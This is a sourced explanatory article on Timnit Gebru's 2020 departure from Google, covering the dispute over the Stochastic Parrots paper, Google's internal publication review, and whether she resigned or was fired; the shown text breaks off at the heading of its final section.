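# Timnit Gebru's December 2020 exit from Google: resignation or firing?

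## The paper and the order to withdraw it

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in artificial intelligence, lost her job at Google on 2 December 2020. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. For almost two weeks, she and her superiors had been arguing over a paper about large language models, AI systems that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Gebru and her co-authors had already submitted the paper to a conference, and Google wanted her either to retract it or to remove the names of the Google authors.

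Gebru led the Ethical AI team, a group of about a dozen people in Google Research who studied the social effects of AI, with Margaret Mitchell, who had founded it. Gebru joined in 2018, the same year she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT showed that commercial software for detecting gender in photographs of faces worked almost perfectly on white men and badly on Black women. According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, both team leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a Google Brain veteran whom they had come to see as an ally. Bengio reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering. Above her was Jeff Dean, the senior vice president who ran Google Research. Kacholia, not Bengio, gave the order to withdraw the paper. Two weeks after Gebru's exit, members of the team asked management to remove Kacholia from their reporting line, according to Eidelson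 and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*.

Most of what outsiders know about the second half of November comes from Gebru herself. On 1 December she described the events in an email to Brain Women and Allies, an internal Google list. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the full text. She described the events again on 14 December in an interview with MIT Technology Review, on which Google declined to comment. Simonite's Wired article is the fullest reconstruction, but Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, a blog post about it, fairly warned that the article's sources seemed to be mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's side.

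### The paper and Google's stake in its subject

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other Google teams working on "responsible AI" attended, but nobody from theirs had been invited. That month Gebru sent a private message on Twitter to Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, asking whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, but she proposed that they write something together and sent an outline within two days, according to CNN Business' *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*. About a month later they submitted a finished paper to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which Gebru had helped to found.

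The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether building ever larger language models was worth the harms and risks. Training them takes a great deal of energy. One earlier study had put the emissions from a single, unusually energy-intensive training procedure at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. The people climate change hits first seldom speak the languages the models serve. The paper also warned that text from the internet over-represents dominant views, and that the collections had become too large for anyone to document what was in them. Work on bigger models drew researchers away from other approaches, including ones that might get closer to understanding language. The last concern was that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together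 according to patterns in its training text, without reference to meaning, yet readers take the result as if somebody had meant it. The paper interpreted other people's findings and reported no new experiments. The draft that Google objected to had 128 references, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

Seven people wrote the paper. Bender (2021), in a set of lecture slides titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, named them as herself, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Five of the seven worked at Google. The conference version lists only four authors, one of them under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the acknowledgments, Bender and her remaining co-authors explain that some of the seven "were required by their employer to remove their names". This note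 confirms in print, from the authors' side, that Google insisted on removing names. Otherwise, the evidence for this would be accounts of private conversations.

Google had invented much of the technology under criticism. Its researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017 and its own model, BERT, a year later. CNN Business reported that the company began using such models on one in ten English-language searches from the United States in late 2019, and on nearly all English queries about a year later. Vice put Google Search's revenue at $26.3 billion for a single quarter. Kahn (2020) pointed out in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* that Google's cloud business also had an interest in the technology, because BERT ran best on processors that only Google's cloud customers could rent.

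That is a possible motive for the order, but Kahn also gave reasons to doubt it. Other researchers had already published many of the same criticisms. OpenAI, whose only commercial product at the time was the language model GPT-3, depended more on the technology than Google did, yet it discussed bias and environmental harm in its own paper on GPT-3. An academic who read the Parrots paper after its submission told Simonite that it was "middle of the road".

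### How publication review worked

Google staff who wanted to publish research outside the company first needed approval through an internal process called publication review. In December 2020, Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin cited eight current and former employees who said the standard check looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

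During 2020 Google added a further round of review for "sensitive topics". Three employees dated the change to June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis, the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation, or bias in Google's own services. The paper discusses the risks of language models and names Google's BERT more than a dozen times, so it looks like a candidate for this review, but Dave and Dastin could not determine whether it went through it.

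Google's reviewers handled other awkward papers that year by negotiating over wording. A senior manager told researchers studying recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and they removed every reference to Google products. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about another paper, on the tendency of language models to reproduce private data from their training text, before Google published it without a passage on legal risks. Mitchell called such interference censorship where it had no basis in high-quality peer review, but both papers came out. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that conversations with public relations and policy staff had "watered down" earlier results, and that she expected the same again.

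### From approval to the order

Vice reported that the Parrots paper entered publication review on 7 October 2020 and was approved the next day. Nobody seems to have complained at the time, but Dean later objected that one day was too little notice, and Gebru's colleagues responded with figures on how quickly Google approved other papers.

Gebru had been open about the paper within Google. Dean wrote in her annual review that October that she should help other teams make language software consistent with Google's principles for AI. She replied that she was drafting a paper on the subject with Bender, and he answered that it was "definitely not my area of expertise" but that he would learn from reading it. Gebru also told the communications department about the project and mentioned it to Marian Croak, an executive on an internal review council, who asked for a copy. Simonite quoted the exchange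 with Dean, so it is better documented than most of the story. It shows that Dean, the head of research, knew of the paper, but not that he had read it or approved of its contents.

Gebru wrote in the mailing-list email that she had warned public relations and policy staff before she began writing, and that in two months she had heard nothing from them except requests for updates. Her account is the only source for this. She also wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the draft for comment, which Bender confirmed to CNN Business. Bender said that she and her co-authors expected the paper to "ruffle some feathers" and had sought out readers who might dislike it.

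The dispute began on Thursday 19 November. By Gebru's account, a meeting set for half past four appeared on her calendar at around two that afternoon, and nobody would tell her what it was about. Kacholia then told her that "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru objected that most people would be away that week and that the date was unrelated to the conference's timetable. According to Simonite, Gebru recalled that Kacholia attributed the decision to a group of product leaders and others inside the company and was vague about what they disliked, and Gebru cried.

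In the mailing-list email, Gebru mentioned only the demand to retract the paper. In other accounts, including an interview carried by NDTV, she said that if she would not retract it, Google at least wanted its employees' names removed. Under that second option, Bender and McMillan-Major could still have published the full paper without Google being associated with it, but Gebru would have given up credit for her own work without knowing what was wrong with it.

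### The document that Bengio could not send

Gebru asked what the objections were and who had made them. Kacholia gave Bengio a document describing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day, 26 November. Gebru described the document to her colleagues as "privileged and confidential" and said she was not supposed to know who had contributed to it.

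The document's contents are known only through Gebru's memory and the notes she made at the time. By her account, it proposed no specific edits. The reviewers complained that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture of the technology, and they said that all of Google's uses of language models were "engineered to avoid" the pitfalls the paper described. If her account is accurate, the first two complaints concern tone and balance, which authors can usually address by revising. The third is a factual claim about Google's products that outside researchers could not check, and the authors could hardly have included it in the paper without seeing the evidence.

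Google later told Simonite that managers were not more open with Gebru partly because they feared she would spread the feedback inside the company. She did have a history of arguing in front of colleagues. In the summer of 2020, she answered an enthusiastic post about a new text generator, on an internal list for AI papers, with a warning about racist and sexist output. She then rebuked the researchers who replied to the post without mentioning her comment. One Google researcher told Simonite that such episodes made some people avoid her. The fear is therefore believable, but it doesn't fit well with what the managers did. Bengio read the feedback to Gebru, so she could write down the substance and repeat it to anyone. The arrangement did withhold the exact wording and the reviewers' names, which kept her from answering a particular critic on a particular passage. Gebru's complaint to hundreds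 of colleagues on 1 December cannot have been the reason for the secrecy, because it came afterward and was largely about the secrecy itself.

It is still unclear who was behind the objections. In an email to staff on 3 December, Dean wrote that a "cross functional team" had reviewed the paper and described the decision as one "that Megan and I ultimately made". Six months later, Simonite still found it unclear exactly who had decided to stop the paper, or why. Both statements can be true if Dean and Kacholia made the final decision on a complaint that began elsewhere, as Gebru's memory of the 19 November meeting also suggests. She told MIT Technology Review that she suspected certain vice presidents, whom she did not name, and that she could not imagine Dean starting it. A Google employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and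 advertising. Others guessed that there was a turf war with the responsible-AI teams that worked more closely with product managers. No published document establishes which, if any, of these suspicions is correct.

### The reply and the second demand

Gebru spent the rest of Thanksgiving writing a six-page answer, which she called "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still did not know whose feedback it was. She responded to the objections as far as she could reconstruct them, and asked how she might revise the paper instead of withdrawing it, and whether the reviewers wanted a section added or something removed. She also called the affair disrespectful to her team and asked for a discussion across Google Research about how managers should treat researchers. She sent the document to Kacholia on Friday 27 November, the day of the deadline, hoping there was "at the very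 least an openness for further conversation rather than just further orders".

Other researchers at Google told Simonite that papers on AI quite often alarmed someone in the company before publication, and that authors could usually work through the objections with their managers. Gebru had asked for the same treatment in her reply. Kacholia responded on Monday 30 November. According to Gebru, Kacholia answered none of her questions and asked her to confirm by email that she had either retracted the paper or removed the names. Simonite described the request in the same terms. By then Gebru was in New Mexico, on a road trip she had planned before the dispute. She tweeted about "censorship and intimidation" of people who work on AI ethics, and the next day she wrote to Kacholia with her conditions for staying at Google.

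## Jeff Dean's reasons for rejecting the paper, and the replies

On 3 December 2020, the morning after Gebru lost her job, Jeff Dean emailed Google's research staff with the company's reasons for rejecting the paper. He complained that the authors had given Google's reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks and had ignored too much relevant research. The next day he posted the email publicly with a longer note, which he described on Twitter as "some thoughts on our research process", according to The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*. When reporters asked about Gebru's exit, Google declined to comment and referred them to the email, according to Fortune (2020).

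### One day's notice

The dates support Dean on the short notice. The paper entered publication review on 7 October and was approved on 8 October. But Dean also wrote that "instead of awaiting reviewer feedback, it was approved for submission and submitted", conceding that the authors had permission. He did not say who gave it or whether giving it broke a rule. If the approval came too early, whoever granted it was at least partly at fault, and Dean did not allege that the authors had approved their own paper.

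Gebru's colleagues replied on 7 December in the team letter, which they published through Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind the 2018 staff walkouts. They had collected data on Google's internal reviews and approvals. According to Vice, most took place right before the deadline and 41 percent took place after it. These figures don't directly show how many researchers broke the two-week rule, because they record when approvals came and not how long reviewers had to read. Vice also didn't give the number of papers or the period covered. If the deadline is the conference's, as it was in Dean's complaint, a late approval normally means that the researchers had already submitted the paper. In that case Google's researchers often submitted work before review was over, whereas Gebru and her co-authors had waited for approval. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote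 on Twitter that the easiest way to discriminate is to make strict rules and then choose when to enforce them and against whom.

The two-week rule also can't explain the order to retract the paper. Megan Kacholia gave that order on 19 November, six weeks after the paper entered review on 7 October. Whether the authors should withdraw the paper depended on what the reviewers had found in it.

### The research Dean said was missing

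Dean wrote in the staff email that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said, for example, that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research "showing much greater efficiencies", and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work to reduce it. In his milder public note, he wrote of "some important gaps", according to Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper* (2020), and added that highlighting risks without pointing to ways of mitigating them "misses the mark on helping with these problems".

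Dean's word "disregarded" was too strong. MIT Technology Review, which had a copy of the draft, found that it mentioned several efforts to reduce the size of language models and the computation they need, and several to measure their bias, but argued that these were not enough. In the more detailed published version, Bender and colleagues cite distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computation. They also cite proposals to judge research by its efficiency as well as its accuracy, and online tools for measuring energy use. Some of this may have been added after the dispute, since the published version also discusses Switch-C, a model that Google announced in January 2021.

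Dean's complaint about bias is slightly stronger, because measuring bias is not the same as reducing it. But the draft did propose remedies. According to a December 2020 article in WIRED, it urged developers to document their training text and pointed them to "model cards", a standard way of describing a system's accuracy and weaknesses. Gebru had helped to create these at Google, and the company's cloud division used them. The draft may have neglected technical work on removing bias from the models themselves. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, whose research the draft cited, told WIRED that this was "still work in progress".

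### The energy estimate

Dean's best argument concerns the figure of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the paper's section on energy. The figure came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), which estimated the emissions from an experiment at Google. The experiment was a neural architecture search, in which a program tried out many designs for a language system to find a better one. Strubell and her co-authors estimated that the search would have taken 274,120 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

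In April 2021, Dean and eight co-authors from Google and Berkeley, three of whom had run the original search, published a correction, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021). According to the correction, the search had tested candidate designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winners, whereas Strubell's team had assumed full-size tasks throughout. That assumption alone made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Google's processors and data centres were also more efficient than average, so in total the emissions estimate was 88 times higher than the actual 3.2 tonnes.

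Dean had already raised the matter at a staff meeting in February 2021. According to a Reuters report on a recording of the meeting, published by BusinessLIVE as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he objected to authors using figures "off by close to a factor of a hundred" instead of better ones. He was almost certainly referring to the 284-tonne figure.

A second point supports Dean, though he doesn't seem to have made it. Bender and colleagues wrote in their introduction that environmental impact "scales with model size", and they listed Google's translation model GShard among the largest models because of its 600 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But GShard uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each piece of text. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training it took 24 megawatt-hours, against 1,287 for OpenAI's GPT-3,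 which has fewer than a third as many parameters. The two models do different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a bigger model need not use more energy. GShard dates from 2020, before Bender and colleagues submitted their draft.

Google had good grounds for wanting the section changed, particularly with its own name on the paper and its own experiment as the example. Withdrawal is much harder to justify. Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited a correction that appeared six months after they submitted the paper. Patterson and colleagues themselves wrote that the stand-in task was easy to miss in the published description of the search. People inside Google were the ones who could have corrected the number, and a reviewer could have done it in two sentences. But the feedback, as Gebru remembered it, proposed no specific edits.

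The correction also did not refute the paper's broader concern. Patterson and colleagues put the emissions from training GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, nearly twice the 284-tonne figure they were correcting, which stayed in the published paper. Their figures for Google's own large models were lower, between 4 and 96 tonnes. They agreed that researchers should report their energy use and that conferences should consider efficiency when judging papers, and they wrote that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors "raise several legitimate issues". Gebru's own defence was weaker. She told Reuters that it was "a really bad look" for Google to be so defensive about a study that many of its peer institutions had cited, but those citations don't show that the study's figure was right.

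### Peer review and company review

Several researchers found the complaint about missing literature odd because the draft had 128 references, a lot for the field. In *On Google and Intellectual Freedom*, a blog post addressed largely to Dean, Ali Alkhatib wrote that computer science papers with more than 100 are rare. He conceded that the count didn't prove the right work had been cited, but thought it obliged Dean to say more precisely what was missing. Gebru and her co-authors had also looked for gaps themselves. She told MIT Technology Review that she had sorted the people she wanted comments from into four groups: builders of large language models, users of them, researchers who study and reduce their bias, and people likely to disagree with the paper. She and her co-authors had collected the replies in a document and still meant to work through them when the order came.

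Bender told WIRED that she and her co-authors would probably add more references, and that doing so is normal in academic publishing and not usually a reason to withdraw a paper. Julien Cornebise of University College London, who had read the draft, called it "very solid and well-researched". The conference's reviewers then accepted it, and the authors presented it on 10 March 2021. Simonite considered the acceptance a blow to Dean's argument, and it was, because independent specialists had judged the work good enough to publish. But it doesn't show that every line was correct, since the reviewers also accepted the 284-tonne figure, which Dean and his co-authors had not yet corrected in print.

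Dean wrote that Google aimed "to rival peer-reviewed journals" in the rigour of its internal review. But peer review and company approval serve different purposes. Peer reviewers are specialists who judge whether the work is sound. They usually send authors written comments, and authors rejected by one journal can try another. Company reviewers check whether a paper reveals secrets, creates legal trouble or embarrasses the business, and they needn't be experts in its subject. An employer is entitled to check work it pays for in this way, but presenting the results as a judgement of the scholarship is misleading.

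The review of Gebru's paper seems to have been only partly scientific. The energy objection was scientific, whatever the motives of the people who raised it. But the procedure was nothing like a journal's, since the authors got no written comments and no chance to revise, and Le Roux had never known Google's reviewers to check a literature review. Gebru remembered a complaint that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems, which was about the company's products. "This is not peer review," she told MIT Technology Review. She described the reviewers as senior people whom the authors did not know and who had somehow been given the power to shut the research down.

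### Other explanations for the rejection

Most outside critics suspected that money, rather than gaps in the literature, explained the order. Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Vice there was "no question" that Google had used research censorship to retaliate against Gebru, and pointed to the profits that language models bring in through search. Whittaker had left Google in 2019 after clashing with its management, and she was inferring its motive from its interests, not speaking from inside knowledge. Google did have a commercial interest in language models. When it presented one of them, BERT, to journalists in October 2019, one asked whether the advertising team used it, and a search executive answered, "I'm sure they must be applying it."

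Google's treatment of other papers is better evidence. A manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in the study on recommendation systems. The draft included concerns that such systems can promote disinformation and unfair results. In the published version, Dave and Dastin found, the systems could instead promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Google's reviewers were willing to protect its products, but they did so by editing the papers, which were still published. Earlier in 2020, Google researchers had published evidence that BERT associated phrases about disabilities with negative language. Gebru's draft cited that study, and WIRED noted that all its authors still seemed to work at Google. It is not obvious why a company that accepted a direct finding of bias in its own model could not accept a survey that mentioned the finding. Mitchell had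 argued to executives that publishing Gebru's paper would help Google by showing that it could police itself.

The turf war theory has the least evidence. It rests on guesses unnamed people made to Simonite, and on the fact that two other responsible-AI teams attended the September meeting on language models and Gebru's did not. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that senior people in Google's cloud division had respected her team and that the trouble "was not from them". That counts against a turf war with the cloud division, and also against the suggestion that the cloud business wanted the paper stopped.

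Gebru's record as an internal critic is far better documented. Two months after she arrived, she joined the 2018 walkout over sexual harassment and wrote to colleagues about "toxic men" at Google, which led to a meeting with Dean and a human resources representative. In 2019 she, Mitchell and two others circulated a document alleging that women in Google's research teams served as "punching bags". She recalled that when she was about to become a manager, Samy Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of his superiors, whether she knew that she could get fired for things. But Google did promote her, and Dean gave her a glowing annual review in October 2020, weeks before the order.

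None of this links her record to the decision about the paper. Her record would better explain how her managers handled the dispute than the original objection. They refused her the negotiation that other researchers usually got, partly because they did not trust her to keep the feedback to herself. Both explanations could be true, since someone in a product team may have disliked the paper for commercial reasons, and executives who were tired of Gebru may then have been unwilling to negotiate. Gebru said in December that she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper" and that she was still trying to work out what had happened.

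### Changes to the review process in 2021

On 19 February 2021 Google announced that it would streamline its process for publishing research, among other changes that followed an internal inquiry into Gebru's exit, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). At a staff meeting that day, Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said that teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks, that it would be in general use by the end of June, and that most papers would need no extra vetting.

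A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would require more input from lawyers, product teams and other experts at the company. Under such a rule, Gebru would have heard from her paper's critics earlier, and perhaps openly, but product teams would have had a formal say in the paper.

On 8 February Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, wrote to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers to the paper he had co-written on private data in language models. According to BusinessLIVE, he said the lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete references to Google's technology and the finding that a model had leaked copyrighted content. Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had corrected legal terms used inaccurately. That may explain the removal of "breach",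 another word Carlini listed, but "concerns" is not a legal term.

Carlini stayed for four more years. When he left for Anthropic in March 2025, he wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" than when he joined in 2018. He blamed the leadership of Google DeepMind, which by then included Google's Brain research group, and said he had managed to publish only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules.

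## The conditions, the mailing-list email and Google's answer

On Tuesday 1 December 2020, during her road trip, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she gave Megan Kacholia, the vice president who had ordered her to withdraw the paper, her conditions for taking her name off it and staying at Google. In the second, she told members of the internal mailing list Brain Women and Allies to stop writing documents about diversity. The next day, Kacholia replied that she refused the conditions, accepted what she called Gebru's resignation, and was ending Gebru's employment immediately because of her email to the list.

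### The conditions email

Nobody seems to have published the full text of the conditions email. Both sides agree that Gebru sent it, and both base arguments on it. Google says she resigned in it, but outsiders have only descriptions of the email from which to judge that claim. Google could release it but has not. Gebru lost her work account on 2 December and may not have a copy. She may say more in her memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, which Simon & Schuster has scheduled for 16 February 2027.

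Simonite gives the most detailed description. By his account, Gebru offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team wouldn't be too destabilised.

Others described the conditions a little differently. According to NPR's *Ousted Black Google Researcher*, Gebru asked for an explanation of the process and a list of everyone who took part in the decision. Kahn (2020), citing an interview Gebru gave to Bloomberg, mentioned "clear guarantees" that the same thing wouldn't happen again in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*. Jeff Dean told staff that Gebru had demanded the identities of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and "the exact feedback".

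These descriptions are fairly consistent. Gebru wanted to know who had objected to the paper and what they had said, and she wanted Google to handle future reviews differently. Dean mentioned only the first of these, though he allowed for others by writing of "a number of conditions". He also left out her offer to take her name off the paper, so his email did not show that she had proposed a compromise.

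Simonite counted two conditions. Kacholia refused "#1 and #2" in her reply, so there were at least two. There may have been a third that she accepted or did not address.

Gebru offered less than Google had asked for, which was to retract the paper or remove the names of all five Google authors. In a tweet quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, she described her offer as "I'll take my name off this paper", which covers only one of the five names. Nobody who described the email said what would happen to the other four. Simonite wrote at one point that she had "offered to kill her own paper", but this doesn't match his fuller description or her tweet.

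The most important point in the dispute is what Gebru said would happen if Google refused her conditions. In the same tweet, she wrote that if Google couldn't meet them, "then I can work on a last date". In another, she said that she had "asked for simple conditions first" and had promised to respond when she was back from vacation. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to negotiate the last date after her return. According to Dean, she said she would "leave Google and work on an end date". His wording is blunter than hers, but "a last date" is hard to read as anything but the last day of her job.

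The version least helpful to Gebru comes from her own interview with Bloomberg on 3 December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), which carried the interview, she had told Kacholia that without more discussion "she would plan to resign after a transition period". The quoted words are a reporter's paraphrase, so they don't prove that Gebru used the word "resign" in the interview or the email, but they are how Bloomberg's reporters understood her after hearing her side.

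Later in December, NPR reported that Google had taken Gebru's words as an offer to resign, but she said she had only threatened to. Steve Inskeep, who interviewed her for NPR's *Google Researcher Discusses Departure*, described her message in even weaker terms, saying she had written an objection "referring to the possibility that she might have to leave".

In most of these versions, including Gebru's own, she would leave if Google refused. None gives a date, and Kacholia confirmed in her reply that Gebru had a later departure in mind. Google read the email as an advance resignation that became final when it refused her conditions. Gebru's reading was that a refusal would lead to a conversation after her holiday about how and when she would go, and that she still had a job until then. Her promise to respond after the holiday would support her reading, but her own account is the only evidence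 that the email contained it.

### The mailing-list email

Platformer, technology journalist Casey Newton's newsletter, published the second email in full, and Bloomberg also obtained a copy, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google head of ethical AI fired over research paper* (2020).

Gebru began her email with hiring. She had been contributing to a document by two colleagues who were dismayed that "this org seems to have hired 14% or so women this year". Her manager, Samy Bengio, had hired 39 percent women, "from what I understand". Kahn pointed out that the email didn't make clear which organisation she meant. In Gebru's interview with MIT Technology Review (2020) two weeks later, the 14 percent referred to Google Research. She gave no headcounts, so we can't tell how many women Bengio's 39 percent represents. She argued that he had "zero incentive" to do better than his peers. She wrote that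 people who spoke up for under-represented groups upset other leaders and made their own lives worse.

Gebru concluded that her colleagues should "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She also dismissed the company's official diversity targets, which she said it never met. She rejected calls for more mentorship because she thought the real problem was "toxic environments".

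She then retold the dispute over the paper, up to the second order to retract it, and asked her readers to imagine it happening to them. She asked whether anyone had ever heard of feedback on a paper arriving through "a privileged and confidential document to HR", and whether this happened only to "people like me who are constantly dehumanized".

She named neither the paper nor Kacholia. Nor did she repeat the reviewers' objections, though Google later said that managers had feared she would.

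She did write that she and a colleague had hired lawyers the year before who threatened to sue Google, and that the next day she received an "impact award", which she called "pure gaslighting". Simonite later reported the background. The two women had warned Dean about a male researcher who had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After the man left the company, his lawyers accused them of defaming him, and Google's lawyers advised them to find their own counsel. The women's lawyers replied that Google had a duty to represent its employees, and they heard no more about it. Google didn't comment to Simonite on the incident.

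Gebru ended by suggesting that people who wanted change focus on holding leaders accountable and think about "what types of pressures can also be applied from the outside". Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of the US Congress, which she believed had first forced technology companies to report their diversity figures.

Dean gave staff a harsher summary. He wrote on 3 December that he felt bad that "hundreds of you" had received an email from Gebru "telling you to stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and he asked them not to stop. Gebru had told people to stop writing documents, not to stop work on the programmes, and she wanted them to put their effort into something she thought would work better. But Dean's reading had some basis. She had written that the targets, the discussions and the mentoring "don't matter", and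 a reader who ran a mentoring programme could reasonably have taken this as advice to give it up. Simonite, who was much more sympathetic to her, also wrote that she had dismissed the company's diversity programmes as a waste of time.

Dean said nothing to staff about Gebru's call for outside pressure or her description of the paper's review. In February 2021 he announced that progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews. Simonite thought this might be a quiet concession that Gebru had been right about accountability.

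Gebru sent the email on Tuesday 1 December. In it she complained that she had received an order to retract "once again", and that second order came on Monday 30 November. Kacholia wrote on 2 December that Gebru had sent the email "last night", Dean told staff on 3 December that it had come "just this week", and Simonite also dated it to the Tuesday. Platformer misdated the email, reporting that Gebru had sent it "last week" and lost her job "a few days later", which would put it in Thanksgiving week.

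The order of the two emails is less clear. Simonite described the conditions email first, while Silicon UK reported that Gebru set her conditions after writing to the list. The order makes little difference, because Kacholia had seen both emails before replying.

### Kacholia's reply

Kacholia's reply, the acceptance email, reached Gebru's personal inbox on the night of 2 December, while she was in a rented flat in Austin, Texas. She posted the text on Twitter, and Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reproduced it. Simonite later quoted the main phrases in almost the same words. The early Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times attributed the message to Dean, but a later version in BusinessLIVE correctly named Kacholia.

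Kacholia thanked Gebru for making her conditions clear and went on, "We cannot agree to #1 and #2 as you are requesting." She did not explain why. The words "as you are requesting" might suggest that Google could have agreed to something more modest, but she didn't propose an alternative.

The next sentence is the one Gebru disputes. "We respect your decision to leave Google as a result," Kacholia wrote, adding that the company was accepting her resignation. Kacholia put the refusal and the acceptance in the same message, so Gebru had no chance to drop the conditions and stay, or to suggest a departure date. If Gebru had already decided to leave, as Kacholia assumed, there was nothing left to ask her, but otherwise Kacholia made the decision for her.

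Kacholia then brought the date forward. She wrote that Google believed "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" because of the email Gebru had sent the night before to "non-management employees in the brain group". Kacholia said that certain aspects of that email showed "behavior that is inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". She did not specify which aspects, but they may have included the advice to stop writing documents, the call for outside pressure and the story about the lawyers. By mentioning the recipients' rank, she implied that a manager should not have written such things to staff who were not managers.

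As a result, Kacholia wrote, Google was accepting the resignation "immediately, effective today". Google would mail the final paycheck, and its human resources department would arrange the return of Gebru's devices "when you return from your vacation". So Kacholia knew that Gebru was away when she ended Gebru's employment.

In her email, Kacholia gave the refused conditions as the reason Gebru was leaving and Gebru's conduct as the reason she had to leave that day. Kacholia thus accepted a resignation but cut the employment short for something Gebru had done. She could instead have accepted the resignation and let Gebru work out a transition, or dismissed her for misconduct without mentioning resignation. The effect of the early end date is partly a legal question.

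Each side later cited the part that supported its account. Dean told staff about the resignation but not the complaint. Gebru's supporters wrote in an open letter that executives had told her that "her termination was immediate" and had used the mailing-list email as a "pretext". Kacholia did end Gebru's employment immediately and cite that email, but she never used the word "termination".

### How the news spread

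Gebru learned of her exit when one of her direct reports sent her a message with a shocked emoji and the words "You resigned??", according to Simonite, and she then found Kacholia's email. Kacholia had also written to Gebru's direct reports that she had accepted the resignation. In a later interview with the podcast Reimagining the Internet, Gebru said that she found out when she couldn't log in to her work account, and that she then saw Kacholia's email in her personal inbox. Both versions can be true, since she may have tried to log in after hearing from her team. The team held a video call that night and, by her account, stayed up until four or five in the morning trying to understand what had happened.

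Much less is public about how Bengio learned of it. He was Gebru's direct manager, so Kacholia would normally have acted through him or at least with him. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the company had gone "around Samy", and that he was "horrified by the whole thing". She did not say when he found out or who told him.

Gebru tweeted that Wednesday night, "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies," and added that Google had cut off her work account. She soon qualified this, writing, "No one told me that I was fired," and posted Kacholia's email so that people could read the wording. She had named Dean because Kacholia reported to him and she could not imagine Kacholia acting without his approval. In another tweet, she wrote that she "hadn't resigned".

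Gebru wrote these tweets before either side had settled on its public case. They help her case because they show that she rejected the word "resignation" from the first night, but they also hurt it because they show she knew Google had not told her it was firing her. She concluded that she had been fired because an email ended her job without her agreement and she had lost her account.

In his email to staff on Thursday morning, Dean cited "speculation and misunderstanding on social media". He criticised the paper, described the conditions and wrote, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Platformer and NPR (2020) both obtained the email, and a Google spokesperson sent VentureBeat a link to Platformer's copy when asked for comment, so there is no reason to doubt the text.

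Dean left out the second half of what Kacholia had written, that Google had brought the end date forward because of Gebru's conduct. He mentioned the mailing-list email two sentences after the resignation, as something he felt bad about, and did not connect it with her exit. Anyone who read only his account would have thought that Gebru had made demands, failed to get them and left.

Neither side has publicly changed its position. According to Simonite, Google still maintained in June 2021 that Gebru had resigned. Gebru told NPR in December 2020 that her team had invented a word for what happened, saying Google had "resignated" her. Her Mastodon profile still describes her as "fired from Google in 2020". She attributes the firing there to her writing about large language models and her efforts to raise awareness of workplace discrimination, whereas on the first night she had named only the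 email to the list.

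## Does it count as a resignation or a dismissal?

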